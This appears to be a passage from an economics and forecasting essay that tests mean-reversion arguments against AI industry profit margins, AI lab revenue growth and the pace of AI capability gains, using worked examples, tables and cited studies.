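Grantham expects AI to become a "cost of doing business" that leaves aggregate profit margins about where they were, as computers did in his own industry. When GMO bought its first minicomputer, the firm had an advantage for two or three years. Then every competitor bought one, and margins across the industry returned to normal.

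Suppose a company sells a product for $100 that costs $90 to make, a margin of 10%. AI lowers the cost to $80, and the margin doubles to 20%. Once rivals have the same AI, they can undercut the company, and the price drops to about $89, where the margin is 10% again and customers have the gain. AI can therefore be very useful without making the companies that use it more profitable.

The argument requires competition among the companies that sell AI as well as among those that use it. If only one company sold AI, it could charge almost the full $10 that each user saves, so the profit would move to the supplier instead of disappearing. Grantham expects suppliers to compete hard. He says the Magnificent 7 used to dominate separate markets and are now all competing for the same one. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026,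 about 2% of US GDP.

Heavy spending doesn't always lead to a price war, though. In Grantham's own account of cloud computing, three giants entered the same expensive business, avoided undercutting each other and "made tons of money". The same could happen in AI if only a few companies can afford to keep competing. Lichtenberg adds the optimists' reply that two or three years of high profits before margins normalize would still be worth a lot to early shareholders. This is true, but it supports today's prices only if those prices assume that the high profits are temporary.

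GMO's *7-Year Asset Class Real Return Forecasts* (2026) puts the real return on large US companies' shares at −7.2% a year if interest rates return to what the firm considers normal, and −4.2% if they stay low. Over seven years, these compound to real losses of about 41% and 26%. GMO's Inker and Pease (2026) ask in *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break* whether a growing supply of shares could set off the decline, even if demand for AI holds up.

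### Market power, business mix and high multiples

Grantham concedes that mean reversion has stopped working for the companies most relevant to the AI bubble argument. He thinks the bottom 90% of the market still reverts fairly clearly, while "a few handfuls of stocks" have kept getting stronger. He attributes their success to software markets in which the winner takes nearly everything and to governments that tolerated monopolies. These exceptions make up much of the market's value. J.P. Morgan estimated in September 2025 that 30 companies linked to AI accounted for 44% of the S&P 500.

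Grantham does not think the exception can last. He argues that the return on capital has been stable for about two hundred years and that only a permanent shortage of capital would raise it for good. But this argument concerns the return investors require before they fund a new business. A monopoly can earn far more than that return as long as something keeps rivals out, however much capital is available. The forecast for the largest companies therefore depends on whether AI or the law will break their monopolies, which cannot be predicted from a historical average.

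Margins can also rise because the mix of businesses has changed. Suppose that software and chip companies always have margins of 25% and other companies always have margins of 5%. If software and chip companies make 10% of all sales, the overall margin is 7%. If their share grows to 40%, the overall margin rises to 13%, and it will fall back only if their share of sales does.

Competition may not push margins down under the new mix either, because investors seek a high return on capital rather than a high margin. A grocer that makes 3% on sales of $5 for each dollar invested earns 15% on its capital, and so does a data center operator that makes 30% on sales of 50 cents. Inker accepts this point and treats return on capital as the quantity that should revert. But the new mix cannot be the whole explanation for higher margins, because the return on shareholders' capital has risen too. Inker's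 figures for this return at American companies average 13.4% from 1975 to 1995 and 15.0% over the next twenty years.

Michael Cembalest, the chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, rejects the charge of double counting and argues that high margins justify high multiples. There is a sound basis for this in the standard formula for a company that grows at a steady rate:

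multiple = (1 − g/R) ÷ (k − g)

Here g is the growth rate, R is the return the company earns on new investment, and k is the return its shareholders require. A more profitable company needs to reinvest less of its earnings to grow at the same rate, so it can pay out more. With g = 4% and k = 8%, a company that earns 10% on new investment should trade at a multiple of 15, and one that earns 20% should trade at a multiple of 20.

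So doubling profitability can justify a multiple a third higher, on earnings that are twice as high. But the formula assumes that R lasts forever. If R drops back to 10% on old and new investment alike, the company loses both gains, and its value falls by 62.5%. Cembalest's view is compatible with Grantham's arithmetic, but the two disagree about how long high profitability will last.

Inker's evidence on this point supports Grantham, at least up to 2015. American companies had been among the most profitable in the world for forty years, but after he adjusted for their earnings and for changes in valuation, their shareholders had done no better than those in the median country. He concluded that US stocks deserved a high price relative to the capital invested in them, but not relative to their earnings.

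### When AI profits and costs reach the accounts

Margins could fall even if competition doesn't reduce them, because of how companies account for AI spending. A company that sells AI chips reports its profit as soon as it makes the sale, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips, a charge called depreciation. Chancellor quotes the strategist Gerard Minack, who describes a feedback loop in which rising investment raises profits and rising profits encourage more investment.

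Suppose that buyers spend $100 billion on chips every year, that the sellers keep $55 billion of it as profit, and that the buyers spread each purchase over five years. Before counting any revenue from AI, the effect on total profits is:

| Year | Sellers' profit | Buyers' depreciation | Effect on total profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55 billion | $20 billion | +$35 billion |
| 2 | $55 billion | $40 billion | +$15 billion |
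| 3 | $55 billion | $60 billion | −$5 billion |
| 4 | $55 billion | $80 billion | −$25 billion |
| 5 | $55 billion | $100 billion | −$45 billion |

Spending has to keep growing to preserve the early boost. If it stops after the fifth year, the sellers' $55 billion disappears immediately, while the buyers must still report $80 billion of depreciation in the sixth. Something similar happened after March 2000, when the revenues of internet hardware companies such as Cisco collapsed.

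The buyers have also lengthened the period over which they spread the cost. According to Chancellor, between 2020 and 2025 Meta extended the period for its servers and AI chips from 3 years to 5.5, and Google and Microsoft extended theirs from 3 to 6. Going from 3 years to 6 halves the yearly charge on a new server and makes current margins look better. The longer schedule is right if the equipment is still useful in its sixth year. Chancellor doubts it will be, because progress in chips tends to make old ones obsolete sooner. If he is right, companies will have to write off the remaining cost early.

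This is a stronger reason to expect pressure on margins than a historical average, because the purchases have already happened and the charges will follow a known schedule. How far margins fall will depend on how quickly AI revenue grows to cover those charges.

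## Growth rates: AI company revenue and AI capabilities

AI revenue will have to grow quickly to cover those charges. Skeptics often start from the fact that companies rarely keep growing fast. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), measured this using the accounts of listed American companies from the 1950s to the 1990s. About 3% of companies had faster earnings growth than the median five years in a row, close to the 3.1% (½⁵) expected if each year were a coin toss. Only about one company in ten raised its earnings by more than 18% a year over a decade. Sales growth was somewhat more persistent. Stock analysts' long-term earnings forecasts were too optimistic and had little predictive power.

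This puts φ for earnings growth near 0 in the model described earlier, so a forecaster who knows only that a company's earnings have grown fast should expect roughly average growth next.

### Base rates for OpenAI's sales forecasts

*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compares OpenAI's sales forecast with a base rate, which is how often similar companies grew that fast in the past. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI projected that its sales would grow 108% a year, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. In almost 18,900 five-year records of US public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, average growth was 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6%, and no company had matched OpenAI's forecast.

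Starting from 2025 makes the forecast less extreme. OpenAI expected sales of about $13 billion that year and $200 billion in 2030, which means growth of 72.7% a year. None of the almost 3,700 records of companies that started with $10 billion to $15 billion in sales shows growth that fast either. Oracle forecast that its cloud business would grow 75% a year for five years from a base of $10 billion, which has no precedent among companies of that size.

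A base rate of zero would rule out the forecast whatever happened next, so Mauboussin and Callahan use standard corrections that give it a probability of less than 0.1%. One correction, 3/N, where N is the number of past cases, gives about 0.02% for the 18,900 records. But those records come from only 2,229 companies, and many of the records overlap. Counting each company once raises the probability to 0.13%, which is still small.

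They then list reasons to raise it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram took 28, and OpenAI's sales grew about 250% in 2025. But growth tends to slow as companies get bigger.

### What revenue did next

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, or run rate, which stretches the revenue of a recent month or quarter over a full year. The figures for the two largest AI labs look like this:

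| Company | Period | Annualized revenue | Growth if it lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2023 to August 2025 | $2 billion to $13 billion | 3.2 times |
| OpenAI | August 2025 to August 2026 | $13 billion to over $40 billion | over 3 times |
| OpenAI | End of September to end of November 2026 | about $50 billion throughout | none |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 9 times |
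| Anthropic | First quarter of 2026 | $9 billion to about $30 billion | over 80 times |

The OpenAI figures up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the figures for the following year and for Anthropic in 2025. *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $30 billion in just over a year.

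A forecast of slower growth can be reasonable and still get the timing badly wrong. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that growth as fast as Anthropic's often slows as companies get larger, and that Anthropic's might already be slowing, from tenfold a year to sevenfold. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue run rate in the first quarter.

OpenAI's revenue growth stalled. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's revenue run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below its own expectations. Those expectations must therefore have been around $62 billion. Landymore (2026) adds in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters before customers stopped increasing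 their spending.

Two flat months are weak evidence about a trend. Over the 15 months from August 2025, OpenAI's run rate still grew at a pace that would almost triple it in a year. The missed target is more informative, because OpenAI's planners presumably allowed for some slowing. But a poorly received model and strong rivals were part of the cause, so some of the missing revenue may have gone to other AI companies.

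Despite the stall, OpenAI could still meet the forecast that Mauboussin and Callahan examined. From a run rate of $50 billion, it needs to grow about 47% a year to reach sales of $200 billion in 2030, compared with 72.7% a year at the start. OpenAI has since raised the target to $284 billion, according to The Information. Reaching that would require growth of about 62% a year. The short seller Jim Chanos has suggested that such projections may be "just guesses".

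The combined revenue of several companies can also grow at an increasing rate when no single company's growth speeds up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. In a hypothetical example, one company's revenue starts at $9 billion and triples every year, while another's starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third. A forecaster who expected the total to return to its average growth rate would be wrong until the faster company slowed.

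### When a company has outgrown its comparison group

Fair comparisons for either lab are hard to find. Axios compares Anthropic with Google, whose revenue grew from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, and with the software company Snowflake, whose revenue took a decade to reach $1 billion. Google's revenue multiplied by about 2.5 each year, from a much smaller base. Anthropic has outpaced both companies, which are among the fastest-growing on record.

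A forecaster can widen the comparison group to get more cases, but most of them will then be mature businesses, such as retailers and utilities, that have little in common with an AI lab. If the group includes only companies that introduced a technology as widely useful as AI, almost no cases remain, and the estimate depends mainly on the correction for small samples. Mauboussin and Callahan mention another correction, 1/(N+2), where N is the number of past cases. It gives 0.03% for their 3,700 records, 8% for ten past cases without a success, and 50% for no past cases.

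The choice of starting probability matters because new evidence multiplies a forecaster's starting odds. Suppose OpenAI's results so far are 50 times more likely if it is going to meet its target than if it isn't. Those results would raise a starting probability of 0.1% to about 5%, and one of 5% to about 72%.

In a follow-up, Morgan Stanley accepts that base rates change over time and that past results don't make OpenAI's projected growth unachievable. Companies that depend on software and other intangible assets have shown they can grow quickly. But there have been many disruptive inventions since 1950, and most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies.

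Nvidia has already grown faster than earlier companies of its size. It sold $27 billion of chips and other products in its 2023 fiscal year and more than twice as much in a single quarter of 2025. This shows that a very large company can grow this fast for a few years, but the growth comes from customers' spending on the AI boom, so it is poor evidence that the boom will last.

### Whole economies

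Countries' growth rates also tend to fall back after a fast decade. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers warned against extrapolating the rapid growth of China and India. They found that a country's growth in one decade poorly predicts its growth in the next. In earlier work with William Easterly and Michael Kremer, they had found a correlation between decades of 0.1 to 0.3. With a correlation of 0.2, a country growing 4 percentage points faster than the world average would be expected to grow only 0.8 points faster in the following decade.

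"Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean" correctly warned in 2014 that China's growth would slow. The official growth rate fell from 7.4% that year to 5.0% in 2024, which was still well above average.

Skeptics use similar reasoning against forecasts that AI will cause explosive economic growth, which Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines as world growth of more than 30% a year. Pritchett and Summers's result can't show that the world's average growth rate will stay the same, because they compared countries with one another. Their result would be the same if growth doubled everywhere, just as Secrist's would have been if every firm's profits had doubled.

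The skeptics' better evidence is that income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year for some 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. Davidson replies that this is a short period. Over thousands of years, world growth rose from almost nothing to a few percent a year, so a forecast made in 1700 from average past growth would have been far too low. The skeptics need a reason to expect that AI, like electricity, won't push growth above its trend, for instance that some essential work will remain slow because AI can't do it. That argument may well be right, but the 2% average gives it little support.

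### The average pace of AI progress

The record for AI capabilities is only a few years long. The best-known measure comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

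In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. A forecaster who expected mean reversion would have used the 210-day rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so nine months later, in May 2026, the best model would have reached about 5.6 hours at the historical rate or 9.3 hours at the 2025 rate. By then METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that progress was faster than either rate.

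Greenblatt also records an error in the opposite direction. It had been reasonable to argue that models would reach 8 hours by August 2025, because labs were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes). Progress was faster than average, but the expected jump did not happen.

The unit of measurement affects what counts as a normal pace of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. That made extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' rate of improvement can therefore change even while the doubling time of their horizons stays constant.

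### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Some writers accept that AI progress has sped up but doubt that it will keep accelerating. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) argues this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when they started to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. To nostalgebraist, this looks like one speed-up that reached the two companies at different times. If so, the mean has shifted once, and we should expect progress to continue at the new rate, not for the rate to double again.

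Matheus Popst suggests that the acceleration is temporary, because labs are scaling up expensive methods from very low baselines. For example, a lab that spends 1% of its training budget on a new method can increase that spending tenfold twice. After that, the method takes up the whole budget, and spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. This argument doesn't rely on a historical average, and someone could test it by looking at how much labs spend on these methods.

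Limits on money work the same way. If a lab spent $10 billion on training in the first year and tripled the amount every year, it would spend $810 billion in the fifth, more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026. Investors would probably stop funding this growth well before then. Shortages of chips, electricity or useful training data could also slow progress, at times that depend on supply and can't be inferred from how unusually fast progress has been.

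The main counterargument is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR investigated this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

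Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra and nostalgebraist disagree about what is causing the acceleration. The growth rate should keep rising if better models are speeding up the research that produces the next models, but level off if Anthropic has simply adopted a method that OpenAI had first.

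### Tests that stop at 100%

A test score has to flatten as it approaches 100%, even if the ability behind it keeps growing steadily. Suppose a model's ability rises by one point a year, and each point multiplies its odds of answering a typical question by about 2.7:

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
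| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Someone looking only at the scores would see a boom in the second and third years and then a return to slow progress. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. After models neared the top score on MMLU, a broad exam, its lead author helped create Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% for Gemini 3.1. Scores on the new test are also capped at 100%, so they will eventually flatten too.

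Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR runs out of long tasks to measure them with. METR rejects S-shaped curves for forecasting because it has seen no slowdown in the data. The early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings, and a forecaster who fits one now is mostly guessing where it will level off.

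### The acceleration in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids this problem for now because it isn't close to any known floor. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss is lower when it gives the right piece a higher probability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the new pace raises the typical probability of the right piece by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

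Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pretraining was still producing gains. A forecast for the rest of 2026 based on the average of the previous three years would have been far too low. But that average was itself unusual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. He also passes on doubts about the measurements, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and a change in how models split text into pieces may have distorted the early scores.

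In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) attributes the jump to OpenAI struggling to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixing the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the level of pretraining had fallen below its trend and is now catching up. This is also mean reversion, but upwards, and it produces an abnormally high growth rate while it lasts.

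The choice of average therefore matters a lot. The old slope is 0.022 a year, the new one is 0.156, and the average over the whole record is about 0.05. If gw is right, progress should slow once the backlog is gone, perhaps to near the whole-record average. If AI is now speeding up pretraining research, none of the three is a good target for reversion. Nine months of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

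Other measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the gap between perplexity and capability measures to differences in how well models use additional output. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's models improved greatly at both between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their loss barely changed.

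### The forecasters' record

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how well people predict AI progress. In 2022 it asked specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) about scores on three AI tests and about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened by mid-2025:

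| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Their forecasts are consistent with assuming that a burst of progress would fade, and superforecasters are known for relying on base rates. But we can't infer their reasoning from the probabilities alone. The forecasters may have known little about recent research, expected scores to flatten near the ceiling, or not foreseen how much labs would spend. The four outcomes also depend on the same advances in language models, so the errors in forecasting them are far from independent.

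The same forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies, which is evidence that they don't expect slow change in general. Their errors on AI therefore fit mean reversion, but nobody has shown that mean reversion caused them. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters what pace they considered normal and checking whether their forecasts moved towards it.

### Better models and slower sales

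OpenAI's history shows that capabilities and revenue can be only loosely connected. Between the end of 2023 and August 2025, its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $13 billion while its pretraining loss hardly improved. In the fall of 2026, its revenue stopped growing for two months even though it had a model with a far lower loss than GPT-5.2's.

Competition can produce the second pattern, as it can with margins. If a new model can do twice as many jobs for customers, but rivals force the company to halve the price of each job, revenue stays the same. Customers may also find a model less useful than its test results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times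 longer than Google's.

Revenue can grow without better models as more businesses adopt existing ones, so a slowdown in AI research would not by itself stop sales from growing. A bubble forecaster could also be right that OpenAI's sales will disappoint investors even if AI research keeps accelerating.
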